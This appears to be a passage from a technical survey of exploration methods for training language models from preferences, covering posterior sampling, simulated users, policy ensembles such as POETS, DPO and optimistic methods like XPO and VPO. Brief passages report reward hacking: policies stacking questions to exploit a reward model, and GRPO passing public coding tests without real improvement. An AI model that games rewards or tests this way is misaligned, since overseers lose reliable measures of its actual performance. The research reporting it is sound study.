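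Uncertainty about how a conversation unfolds is different from uncertainty about the policy's weights. Engineers who know every weight know the exact probability of every response, but they may still not know how students will reply. They may also be unsure which weights to use even if they know how students reply. The two uncertainties are harder to separate if a language model simulates the user, because uncertainty about the simulator's weights is then uncertainty about the dynamics. If the same model also writes the assistant's responses, each draw of its weights changes both the policy and the predicted dynamics.

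### A question that pays off one turn later

Suppose the student is equally likely to need an extension or to want to apologise for work they have already submitted. An email that fits is worth 1 and one that doesn't is worth 0, so writing an email immediately is worth 0.5 on average. Asking which situation applies annoys the student, which subtracts 0.1. If the student answers, the next email fits. If the student gives up, the conversation ends without an email, which is worth 0. If q is the probability that the student answers, asking is worth q − 0.1 on average, so asking first is better when q is above 0.6.

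A rater who sees only the first turn compares a finished email with a question that doesn't complete the task, and may well choose the email. Lang and colleagues point out that such choices are very hard to judge without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant does next, so they collect preferences between complete conversations.

Complete conversations only help if some of them contain the question. Suppose the algorithm has asked three students and only one answered. With a uniform prior, the posterior for q, the probability that a student answers, has a mean of 0.4. An algorithm that planned with this mean would value asking at 0.3 and never ask again. But about 18% of draws from the posterior are above 0.6, which is high enough to favour asking. If each of two policies uses its own draw, then in 29% of rounds one policy asks and the other writes immediately, which gives the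 rater an informative comparison. If q is really 0.9, further replies soon correct the low estimate. After 20 more questions and 18 answers, about 99% of draws favour asking.

Now suppose the annoyance is also uncertain, and equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. If it is 0.4, asking is the better opening only when q is above 0.9, so at the start asking is better in about 9% of joint draws of q and the annoyance. The student's reply is evidence about q, and the rater's choice between the conversations is evidence about the annoyance. An algorithm that fixed q at 0.4 and represented only the uncertainty about the annoyance would never ask, because asking is worth less than 0.5 at either level of annoyance.

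### Representing what users might say

Counting transitions works for six states, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens. Almost none of them will occur twice, and regret bounds that grow with the number of states are too loose to be useful. For a language model, computing the best policy for each draw could also require a separate training run. Any practical version therefore needs a model that generalises between replies and a way to approximate planning with little compute.

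Most current work uses one simulated user, which amounts to a point estimate of the dynamics. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of simulator matters. They trained assistants from the same starting model and changed only the simulated user. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with a language model playing the role of a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting model, no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%.

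Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to role-played users who are too cooperative and predictable, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Making one simulator's replies more random would not represent epistemic uncertainty, just as sampling from one policy does not. A posterior over dynamics would need several simulators that fit the recorded conversations about equally well but predict different reactions to something new.

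Language models can also store such beliefs as text. Arumugam and Griffiths had one model write down what was known and unknown about an environment, a second turn this into a specific hypothesis, and a third act as if the hypothesis were true. In Wordle, the hypothesis was the hidden word, because that word determines everything that follows. For the student, it could be the situation behind the request. The experiments used numerical rewards instead of preferences. In a task with random transitions, regret grew steadily with OpenAI's GPT-4o but matched that of classical posterior sampling with the more capable o1-mini. Performance still got worse as the number of states and actions increased.

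It may be simpler to avoid modelling replies. If raters judge an opening by how the whole conversation turned out, a reward model can learn the long-run value of asking. Uncertainty about q then becomes part of the uncertainty about that value, which an ordinary reward ensemble could represent. Arumugam and Griffiths note that most attempts to extend posterior sampling to neural networks likewise keep a posterior over the long-run value of actions rather than over the environment.

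Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, show that judging responses by their outcomes helps even without an estimate of uncertainty. They trained models to ask users what they meant by ambiguous factual questions, and GPT-4 simulated the users in the evaluation. Before preference training, a version of Llama 3 scored 31.5 on F1, a measure of how well its final answers matched what the users wanted. Training it on the choices of a reward model trained on single-turn preferences gave 30.9, while training it on the outcomes of simulated next turns gave 36.5. These models always asked a question. When the model also had to decide whether to ask, training on outcomes raised the score only from 28.2 to 29.1.

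Real users appear to benefit as well. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards responses for their effect on later turns, which it estimates by simulating conversations. In a study with 201 people, it increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

Looking further ahead does not correct a faulty reward model, though. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that policies trained over several turns exploited some of the same weaknesses as policies trained on a single turn, for example by stacking several questions together. A policy that learned the value of asking questions from such a reward model might keep questioning the student long after it had enough information to write the email.

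An advantage of separate beliefs about dynamics over a single estimate of long-run value is that they can be updated using conversations no rater has judged. The better simulator in the study by Suh and colleagues learned from such conversations. With millions of them, little uncertainty would remain about how users respond to familiar messages. The sampled dynamics would differ mainly in how users respond to messages the assistant rarely sends, which would include questions if it rarely asks them.

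## Using a set of policies to represent uncertainty about both

When a task consists of a single response, the dynamics are known, so the only uncertainty is about which responses people prefer and which policy is best. One view is that a single posterior can cover both. A policy trained with KL regularisation encodes a reward function, so a set of plausible policies is also a set of plausible reward functions. An algorithm can sample candidate responses from these policies and then use the disagreement among them to decide which pair to show a rater.

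If this is right, engineers could make the improvement that Asghari and colleagues suggested by replacing the reward ensemble with an ensemble of policies, without adding a second ensemble.

### From a reward function to a policy and back

The closed form for the optimal policy comes from rearranging the training objective. For a prompt x, let

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

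Z(x) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Solving the first formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Replacing r in the objective with this expression turns the objective into

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

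The choice of π doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy.

Putting any other policy in place of π* in the formula for r gives that policy's implicit reward. However, nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided this problem by using the fact that choices depend only on differences in reward. Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels:

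$$\Delta_\pi(y, y') = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

Computing this gap takes only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the two responses. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss, which trains the policy directly on choices:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = \ln\big(1 + e^{-\Delta_\pi(y_w,\, y_l)}\big)$$

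Here y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the other one. Rafailov and colleagues found that, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, and did at least as well at summarisation and dialogue.

They also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Adding such a number changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so writing rewards this way loses nothing that could be learned from choices. For example, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 predict the same choice as 1.2 and 0.2.

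A policy's probabilities can be misleading without the reference policy. In the example of the two emails, the reference policy gives the polite one a probability of 0.2. A policy that gives it 0.4 still writes the curt email more often. But with β = 1, its implicit reward is about 1 higher for the polite email, because training doubled that email's probability.

### Three policies that disagree

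Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives two responses equal probability. Three policies in a set give the first response probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, so their implied reward gaps are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The negative gap means the third policy implies that people prefer the second response. Under these settings, each policy's predicted probability that a rater picks the first response equals the probability the policy gives that response, so the variance of the prediction across the three policies is 0.042.

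Another set contains three policies that all give the first response a probability of 0.567. The average output is the same, but every member implies a gap of 0.27, so the variance is zero. Infomax might show this pair to a rater under the first set, but there would be no reason to show it under the second.

Single responses can't distinguish the two sets, because both produce the first response 56.7% of the time. But if we draw one member at random and have it write two responses, they match 59% of the time under the first set and 51% under the second. The same joint test separated a lack of data from real disagreement in the rabbit-and-duck example.

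The size of β determines how much uncertainty about preferences a given spread of policies represents. With β = 0.1, the first three policies imply gaps of only 0.14, 0.04 and −0.08, so the predicted probabilities that a rater picks the first response are 0.53, 0.51 and 0.48. These predictions are nearly the same, even though the policies still generate very different text.

### An early version with a two-token language

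*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023), which appeared in May 2023, the same month as DPO, proposes treating a language model as a policy, a reward function and a simulator at once. The reward for a response is the model's log-probability for it. The model is its own simulator because it can write out any response without an environment. The paper's method, Inclusive Learning From Human Feedback (ILHF), models the probability that a rater picks y over y′ as π(y)/(π(y) + π(y′)). This gives the DPO loss with β = 1 and a reference policy that is uniform over responses.

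With this reference policy, the model learns to produce each response as often as people favour it. In a small example, two thirds of people prefer one token and one third prefer another, while the pretrained model gives the first token a probability of 0.77. ILHF learned to produce the first token two thirds of the time, but REINFORCE with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model did not, at any penalty strength β. If the reward is the logarithm of a token's popularity, the closed-form optimal probability of the first token is 0.87 when β = 1 and falls towards 0.77 as β grows, so it never reaches two thirds.

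In a set of ILHF models, the spread within each member therefore stands for division among people, and disagreement between members stands for a lack of data. The ensemble version works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws each member's starting parameters from a normal distribution centred on the pretrained ones.
2. For each prompt, it picks one member at random, and that member writes both responses.
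3. A rater chooses between them.
4. Every member trains on the choice, but with random "double or nothing" weights, so that one member may count it twice while another ignores it. A penalty keeps the members near the starting parameters.

Xu and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in a synthetic language of two tokens, using 64-token prompts and responses. Each run collected 6,400 choices. Over 20 random seeds, the ensemble learned the target distribution significantly faster than a single model. Larger ensembles learned faster, but each added member helped less. They also used a score that compares how well two models represent the spread of preferences, where 1 means a tie. Ensembles of 10 to 50 members scored between 1.03 and 1.05 against the single model, with no clear trend by size.

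This shows that the idea can work on a toy problem. The experiment compared it with a single policy and with REINFORCE, which received the true reward function. None of the methods used an ensemble of reward models, so the experiment can't show whether it is better to represent uncertainty in the policy or in the reward model. The design is also weak for collecting choices, because the same member writes both responses. A rater therefore never directly compares responses from two hypotheses, as they would in double Thompson sampling.

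### How POETS trains a set of large language models

*POETS* (Policy Ensembles for Thompson Sampling), by Menet, Krause and Rahimi (May 2026), applied the idea to models of up to eight billion parameters. It learns from numerical scores that a program computes, not from human choices, so its loss differs from DPO's.

For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of responses and scores them. Let s(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the implicit reward without its unknown constant, and let a bar denote the average over the group. The loss for a response is

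$$L(y) = \Big[\big(r(y) - \bar r\big) - \big(s(y) - \bar s\big)\Big]^2$$

The first bracket measures how much better the response scored than the group average, and the second measures how much better the policy implies it is. Subtracting the group average removes the normalising constant, which is the same for every response to a prompt.

Suppose β = 1, the reference policy gives the two emails equal probability, and the group contains one of each. The polite email scores 1 and the curt one 0, so their scores relative to the group average are +0.5 and −0.5. A policy that gives the polite email a probability of 0.6 implies relative scores of +0.20 and −0.20. Both are 0.30 too close to zero, so training raises the polite email's probability. The loss reaches zero when the gap between the implied scores is 1, which happens at a probability of 0.73.

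Menet and colleagues prove that for one policy this is essentially GRPO. Averaged over a group that the current policy sampled, a gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to

$$\big(r(y) - s(y)\big) - \big(\bar r - \bar s\big)$$

That is the KL-penalized reward minus its group average, which GRPO also uses. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. This doesn't change where the implied and observed rewards match exactly, but it changes how much weight each prompt gets when they don't. So ordinary GRPO already fits a point estimate of an implicit reward to the scores, and POETS extends this to an ensemble.

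POETS makes the members differ by bootstrapping, which trains each one on a different random resample of the data. The usual bootstrap needs a complete dataset to resample from, but here responses arrive in small batches. In a resample of a large dataset, the number of times an item appears is close to a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so POETS draws a separate random weight from that distribution for each member whenever a new response arrives. The weight is 0 with probability 37%, 1 with 37%, 2 with 18%, and higher otherwise. About six out of sixteen members therefore have a weight of 0 for any given response and don't learn from it.

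This makes disagreement shrink as evidence accumulates. If the algorithm has sampled only one formal email, some members have learned from it and others haven't. Once it has sampled 100 similar emails, the total weight on them typically varies by only about 10% between members, so the members have learned from nearly the same evidence. The random weight noise in Bai and colleagues' method has no mechanism like this.

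POETS generates each response in a group with a single, randomly chosen member. This is the sampling method that worked best in the ten-policy example, where it gave sixteen responses a 16.1% chance of including the excellent one. Every member then trains on every response, whichever member generated it, using its own weights for the responses. POETS can also store recent batches and their weights in a replay buffer and train on them again.

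### What sixteen policies cost

POETS avoids the cost of sixteen separate language models by using a shared trunk and small branches. The trunk is the whole language model, including the matrix W that turns the final features h into one logit per token. Each member i adds a low-rank correction to this last layer only:

$$\text{logits}_i = W h + B_i A_i h$$

Training updates both the trunk and the branches, but the branches learn 10 to 100 times as fast. This helps the members stay different from one another, because less of what each one learns goes into the shared trunk. For Qwen3-8B, a branch of rank 128 has about 20 million parameters, so sixteen branches add about 4% to the model's parameter count.

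Menet and colleagues measured the cost of training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a buffer of four batches.

| | One policy | Eight policies | Sixteen policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating responses (seconds per round) | 81.4 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Training (seconds per round) | 36.6 | 41.1 | 46.1 |
| Total time (seconds per round) | 118.0 | 122.2 | 127.1 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 116.0 | 124.9 | 135.5 |

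Sixteen policies took 7.7% more time and 16.8% more memory than one. Generation takes no longer because each response uses only one branch, and a single batch can mix responses from different branches. Training alone took 26% longer, so the overhead would be larger in a system that spends less time generating text. Eight policies performed about as well as sixteen in a test of ensemble size, and they added only 3.6% to the time and 7.7% to the memory.

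The computing resources an ensemble needs are therefore no longer a strong argument against representing uncertainty about the policy. Each member of a reward ensemble still needs fewer resources, though, because a reward head produces only one score instead of about 150,000 logits.

The drawback is that all members use the same features, so they can differ in which tokens they predict from those features but not in the features themselves. Menet and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the ensemble a poorer approximation to a posterior than separate models would be.

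### Results on design tasks

In the design tasks, the algorithm had to find the best single solution it could with a limited number of evaluations. A program scored every solution. One task was to write an answer to "How do I reset my password?", which was scored by its similarity to a hidden text. Other tasks included designing proteins that stay stable when heated, drug-like molecules, and quantum circuits that prepare low-energy states. Each result is an average over 25 random seeds.

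Without a replay buffer, POETS was the only method consistently among the most efficient on the password, protein and circuit tasks. On molecules, it beat GRPO for all three biological targets and was less sensitive to the learning rate. Adding replay raised POETS's best protein score after 1,000 evaluations from 67.5 to 80.4, while GRPO with replay overfitted to its early solutions.

The results on the circuit task are more mixed. The table shows the best score so far, where higher is better. POETS used a buffer of four batches.

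| Method | After 1,000 circuits | After 8,000 circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 10.11 | 10.31 |
| POETS | 10.77 | 11.52 |
| ToSFiT | 10.81 | 11.58 |
| Evolutionary search by a language model | 11.00 | 11.37 |
| Evolution strategy without a language model | 10.65 | 12.93 |

POETS clearly beat GRPO and roughly matched ToSFiT, which trains one policy with a separate probabilistic reward model. That reward model had an advantage because the true reward was a linear function of the features it received. A simple evolution strategy eventually beat all of them, although it relied on mutation rules that researchers had written for circuits.

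On proteins, POETS did far better early on than evolutionary search with a 284-billion-parameter model, scoring 80.4 against 35.8 after 1,000 evaluations. By 4,000 evaluations the larger model had caught up, with 95.8 against 92.1. The comparison is weak evidence about ensembles because POETS trained a model built for proteins, while the evolutionary search prompted a general one.

In the bin-packing task, the model wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. On the kind of problem used in training, POETS used 1.02% more bins than a theoretical minimum and GRPO used 1.05% more. On problems twice as large, POETS used 0.71% more and GRPO 1.01%. The standard error for GRPO was 0.19 points, so the difference is weak evidence that the ensemble generalises better.

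### Results in mathematics and coding

The reinforcement learning experiments used Qwen3-8B and verifiable rewards. On AIME problems, POETS learned faster than GRPO and overfit less when training repeated problems, either over many passes or through replay. The comparison was slightly uneven because GRPO trained only the language model, while POETS also had fast-learning branches.

The coding experiment controlled for this by giving GRPO one such branch. The models trained on 175 contest problems, with rewards computed from an average of 2.65 public tests per problem. The researchers then ran about 37 private tests per problem. GRPO learned to pass the public tests without a matching gain on the private ones, while POETS improved on both. This is relevant to human feedback because a few public tests, like a learned reward model, measure only part of what people want. However, the added branch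 made GRPO more prone to overfitting. The experiment therefore shows that an ensemble of fast branches avoids a problem that a single fast branch has, but it does not show that POETS outperforms GRPO at its best.

Further tests suggest that the disagreement among members matters. Branches of higher rank gave more diversity and better results. The random weights are one source of that diversity, since making them more alike also made the members more alike. On circuits, GRPO did not match POETS at any strength of KL penalty or entropy reward.

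These tests don't establish that POETS collects better data. An ensemble can also help by making training less sensitive to individual responses, which would explain the results with replay just as well. Wagenmaker and colleagues separated the two explanations in robot experiments by collecting data with one policy and acting with another. They found that the benefit did not come from the data. A similar test for language models would train GRPO on responses collected by POETS, and POETS on responses collected by GRPO.

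### How closely the set resembles a posterior

Menet and colleagues checked whether the members disagree most where their average prediction is wrong. On the three molecule tasks, the correlation between the variance of the implied rewards and the squared error was between 0.47 and 0.50. Even a perfectly calibrated set of normal predictions could not exceed 0.577, because a single error is a noisy measure of uncertainty. The result shows that disagreement is informative, but not that it is the right size, since the correlation would be the same if every variance were ten times too small. The test also used 64 members instead of sixteen, full-rank branches and a frozen trunk, so it doesn't cover the sixteen-member version described above.

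The ensemble in POETS also starts differently from a posterior. A posterior is normally widest before any data arrive, but the branches in POETS start with no effect on the output, so all members are identical. Disagreement then rises quickly and then declines slowly. The researchers chose the branches' learning rate partly to produce this pattern, so the amount of disagreement depends on tuning as well as on the data. Random starting points, as in the ensemble of Xu and colleagues, or fixed prior networks, as in the reward model of Asghari and colleagues, would make the members differ from the beginning.

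The small values of β raise a further doubt. In the mathematics and coding experiments, β was 0.001, and a correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. For a policy's implied rewards to match that gap, training would have to raise the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ relative to the reference policy. A few hundred updates can't come close to that, so the members in those experiments are better described as sixteen partly trained policies than as sixteen reward functions fitted to the data. The molecule tasks used β = 0.1, where a gap of 0.5 requires a factor of only about 150. The calibration test used these tasks, where it is most plausible to interpret the members as reward functions.

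The theory covers an idealised version of POETS, KL-regularised Thompson sampling, which draws a reward function from the exact posterior and follows the policy that is optimal for it. Each member of POETS is by definition optimal for its own implicit reward, so drawing a member at random approximates this procedure without further optimisation. Menet and colleagues prove that with a Gaussian prior over rewards, the exact procedure has expected regret of order √(Tγ_T) after T rounds, where γ_T is the most information T observations could provide about the rewards and regret includes the KL penalty. If the reward is linear in d features, γ_T grows no faster than d log T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

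The proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the true reward function and the sampled one have the same distribution. The best policy therefore does as well on average under the true rewards as the sampled policy does under the sampled rewards. The expected regret then reduces to how much the sampled rewards overestimate the true ones on the responses that the sampled policy generates, and this overestimate shrinks as data accumulate.

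Menet and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is a guarantee for POETS, because nobody has bounded the error from replacing the exact posterior with a bootstrapped ensemble. The theorem also assumes numerical rewards with Gaussian noise, whereas a rater only indicates which of two responses is better.

### Training the set on human choices

Adapting the loss to pairwise choices is simple on paper. The squared error gives way to the DPO loss, and each random weight applies to a whole comparison instead of a single response. Member i would minimise

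$$L_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, \ln\big(1 + e^{-\Delta_{\pi_i}(y_{w,j},\, y_{l,j})}\big), \qquad w_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(1)$$

where j runs over the comparisons. No group average is necessary, since the normalising constant already cancels within each pair.

Suppose a rater picks the first response in the example, where the three policies gave that choice probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Their losses are 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, and the gradients with respect to the reward gap have magnitudes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the third policy is updated most towards the first response because it predicted the choice worst, and the disagreement shrinks. With weights of 1, 1 and 0, the third policy would not be updated on this choice, and the disagreement would remain until more raters had answered.

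Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that training such a set is practical. They split an existing collection of comparisons into separate parts and train one low-rank adapter on each, using a loss close to DPO's. The combined policy consistently beat ordinary DPO with models of seven and eight billion parameters, and the method also worked well at 34 billion.

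However, they use the set to be cautious rather than to explore. Ignoring a rescaling of each member, the combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it. In the ten-policy example, this would keep the excellent answer's probability at about 0.001 even though the tenth policy gives it 0.1, which is the opposite of what collecting new feedback requires. Their method also doesn't collect new comparisons.

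To explore, an algorithm could sample sixteen candidates from randomly drawn members of the set, compute Δ for every pair of candidates under every member, and apply infomax or double Thompson sampling to the predicted choices. If the members share a trunk, scoring a candidate under all of them takes one pass through the trunk and one through the reference model.

One complication is that each member's implicit reward tends to favour what that member writes. If two members each write a response, the first member's implied gap in favour of its own response exceeds the second member's estimate of the same gap by an average of

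$$\beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1 \| \pi_2) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2 \| \pi_1)\big]$$

which is never negative. That is useful if the members have different ideas of what a good email contains. But the divergence adds up over every token, so two members that differ only slightly in phrasing can also appear to disagree about a long response, and infomax could then spend raters' time on pairs of emails that say the same thing in different words.

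## Training one language model to seek uncertain responses

Instead of keeping a set of policies, an algorithm can train a single policy on an objective that rewards uncertainty. This can also reach responses that the current policy rarely produces. The policy moves towards responses that might be good, raters compare them, and training keeps or drops them depending on the outcome.

Optimistic methods train the language model to seek uncertain responses by adding a term to the preference loss, without estimating uncertainty explicitly. ToSFiT, a 2025 method, keeps an explicit model of uncertainty about rewards and trains the policy to match what that model implies about which response is best.

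### Optimism as an extra term in the loss

Optimism is an old principle in reinforcement learning. An optimistic algorithm considers the hypotheses that fit the data and acts on the one that predicts the highest reward. The reward is high if that hypothesis is correct, and otherwise the next feedback tends to show that it is wrong.

In May 2024, three research groups independently worked out how to do this with a small change to DPO. One version is XPO, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. In each round, the current policy writes one response, the reference policy writes another, and a rater chooses between them. The next policy is the one that minimises

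$$\sum_{i} L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\, i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i} \ln \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

where ỹᵢ is the response that the reference policy wrote in round i, and α sets the strength of the optimism. The first sum is the usual DPO loss. The second falls when the policy gives less probability to the reference policy's responses, so it pushes the policy to write something else.

The link to optimism comes from the implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref). If a policy π is optimal for a reward function r, its implicit reward equals r − β ln Z(x), where β ln Z(x) is the highest value of the training objective achievable under r. For a response with a given reward, a lower probability under π therefore means that a higher value is achievable under r.

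Suppose β is 1, the reference policy gives the excellent email a probability of 0.001, and raters have compared only ordinary emails and found them equally good. A flat reward function that gives every email 0 fits these comparisons as well as an optimistic one that gives the excellent email 8 and all others 0. The reference policy is the best policy for the flat function, while the best policy for the optimistic function writes the excellent email 75% of the time and makes each ordinary email about a quarter as likely as before. The log-probability of each ordinary email falls by 1.38, which is exactly the extra value achievable under the optimistic function. Since the DPO loss is the same for both policies, XPO favors the second, and a rater soon sees the excellent email.

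If that email is poor, one rejection can be enough to correct the mistake. With α = 0.01, the extra term favours the optimistic policy by 1.4 in total after 100 rounds, but a single rejection would add 7.3 more to the optimistic policy's DPO loss than to the flat policy's.

The example favors XPO because only one response is unexplored. The extra term lowers the probability of ordinary responses but does not determine which responses gain that probability. In a real language model, some of it could go to kinds of nonsense that raters have never seen and would then have to reject.

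Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the same loss from the other direction in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO). They fit a reward function to the choices and add a bonus for J*(r), the value of the best policy under that reward function. This needs one precaution, because adding 100 to every reward would raise J* by 100 without changing any predicted choice. They therefore require the rewards to average zero under a fixed calibration policy π_cal, which gives

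$$J^{*}(r) = -\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where π_r is the best policy for r. Rewarding a high value again means lowering the probability of certain responses, in this case those that the calibration policy would write. XPO's extra term corresponds to using the reference policy for calibration. With the opposite sign, the same term makes offline training cautious, because it pulls the policy towards π_cal.

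### What the theory guarantees

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail without deliberate exploration. Even with only two responses and a β below about 0.087, some reference policies give the better response so little probability that it may not appear for a very long time. There is a chance, which does not shrink as β does, that every policy in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds (about 134,000 at β = 0.01) falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. This is consistent with the theorem that online DPO improves its own coverage, because that theorem requires a first batch large enough to make up for poor coverage.

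The number of comparisons that XPO needs depends on a different quantity, coverability. For a single prompt, it is

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi,\, y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where π ranges over all the policies that training could produce and μ over all possible sampling distributions. Coverage depends on how well the reference policy happens to cover good responses, while coverability depends on how well the best possible distribution could cover everything. With two responses, a μ that gives each a probability of 0.5 keeps C_cov at 2 or below, even if the reference policy gives the better response one chance in a million. Leaving out the factors for the size of the rewards, XPO gets within ε of the optimum after about C_cov ln|Π|/ε² comparisons, where |Π| is the number of possible policies.

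However, the number of comparisons grows with e^(4R), where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 55 for R = 1 and 160,000 for R = 3. Xie and colleagues point out that all earlier guarantees for Bradley-Terry choices have a similar exponential factor. When one response nearly always wins, the choices provide little information about how much better it is.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The loss is non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi proved a hardness result for algorithms that, like XPO, send raters unfiltered samples from their policies. Their result suggests that this difficulty is a real obstacle.

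The guarantee for VPO is weaker when β is small. Cen and colleagues assume the reward is a linear function of known features and prove that regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T. Their bound also contains the factor e^(2B + B/β), where B limits the size of the reward parameters. With B = 1, that factor is about 20 at β = 1 and about 163,000 at β = 0.1.

### Small gains on language models

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using a preference model in place of human raters. They trained the model for three rounds, and the baseline was the same procedure with α set to zero. The table gives the scores on two benchmarks of chat quality.

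| After round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO started slightly behind and finished about two points ahead. One would expect this from exploration, but Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can change these scores by three to four points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy changed little with DPO (from 73.5% to 72.9%) but rose to 76.0% with XPO.

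They also compared XPO with a model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt instead of two. That model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, which was better than XPO on one benchmark and worse on the other.

Cen and colleagues found a clearer effect in simulated problems, including one with ten options and no language model. On average over 50 runs, a well-chosen α slightly increased regret in the first 100 rounds but reduced it in the long run. They also report gains with language models, using the optimistic version for summarisation and the cautious version for multiple-choice science questions. Only the summarisation test involved exploration, because the cautious version learns from a fixed dataset.

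### Comparisons that leave the important difference unresolved

Optimism determines which responses the policy writes, but the information in a rater's choice depends on both responses in the pair. Li and Yan (September 2025) showed in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that optimistic methods can keep collecting the wrong pairs.

VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose there are three emails, and the first has a reward of 1 while the others have 0. The reference policy gives all three the same probability, and the calibration policy favours the first. There is a 4/9 chance that the first pair doesn't include the best email. In that case the data contain nothing about it, and VPO can choose whichever reward estimates give the highest value. Since VPO measures rewards relative to the calibration policy, those estimates give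 the best email a very low reward and at least one of the others a very high one.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the next policy gives the best email a probability below 0.00005. Raters then repeatedly compare the two bad emails with each other, which provides no evidence about the best one. Li and Yan prove that, for any α, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the optimum for about the first 11,000 rounds.

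One fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy, as XPO does with the reference policy, but this fails in a different way if the reference policy is poor. Suppose the reference policy nearly always writes a curt email with a reward of 0, and gives a probability of 1/10,000 each to an excellent email with a reward of 10 and a decent one with a reward of 8. The new policy's email is almost always compared with the curt one, and the rater almost always prefers the new policy's email. The algorithm learns that the excellent and decent emails are both much better than the curt one, but not which of the two is better.

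With β = 0.1, the policy would write each of the two emails half the time and lose about 0.93 per round. (The general theorem guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.01, because it covers every β up to 1.) The chance that 1,000 rounds pass without a comparison that helps tell the two emails apart is roughly two in three. Infomax with a reward ensemble would probably avoid this problem. The heads would all score both emails above the curt one and differ only on which of the two is better, so infomax would send those two to a rater.

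Both examples are consistent with the earlier guarantees, whose exponential factors allow for delays this long. They show that the delays can happen and are not just an artefact of loose proofs.

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and using the current policy for calibration when choosing the next policy. The policy used for comparison then improves along with the current one. They prove that this algorithm's regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factors. The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1, so regret grows somewhat faster than √T. A poor reference policy does little harm when β is small. In the example with the curt email, it multiplies the main term by 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5.

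The bound is still far from practical for language models. It grows with a power of the number of possible responses, because the analysis includes no prompts and assumes that each response is learned about separately. Li and Yan ran no experiments. XPO could use a remedy similar to theirs, though, because its guarantee also holds if the second response comes from a randomly chosen earlier policy.

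### The same pairing with Thompson sampling

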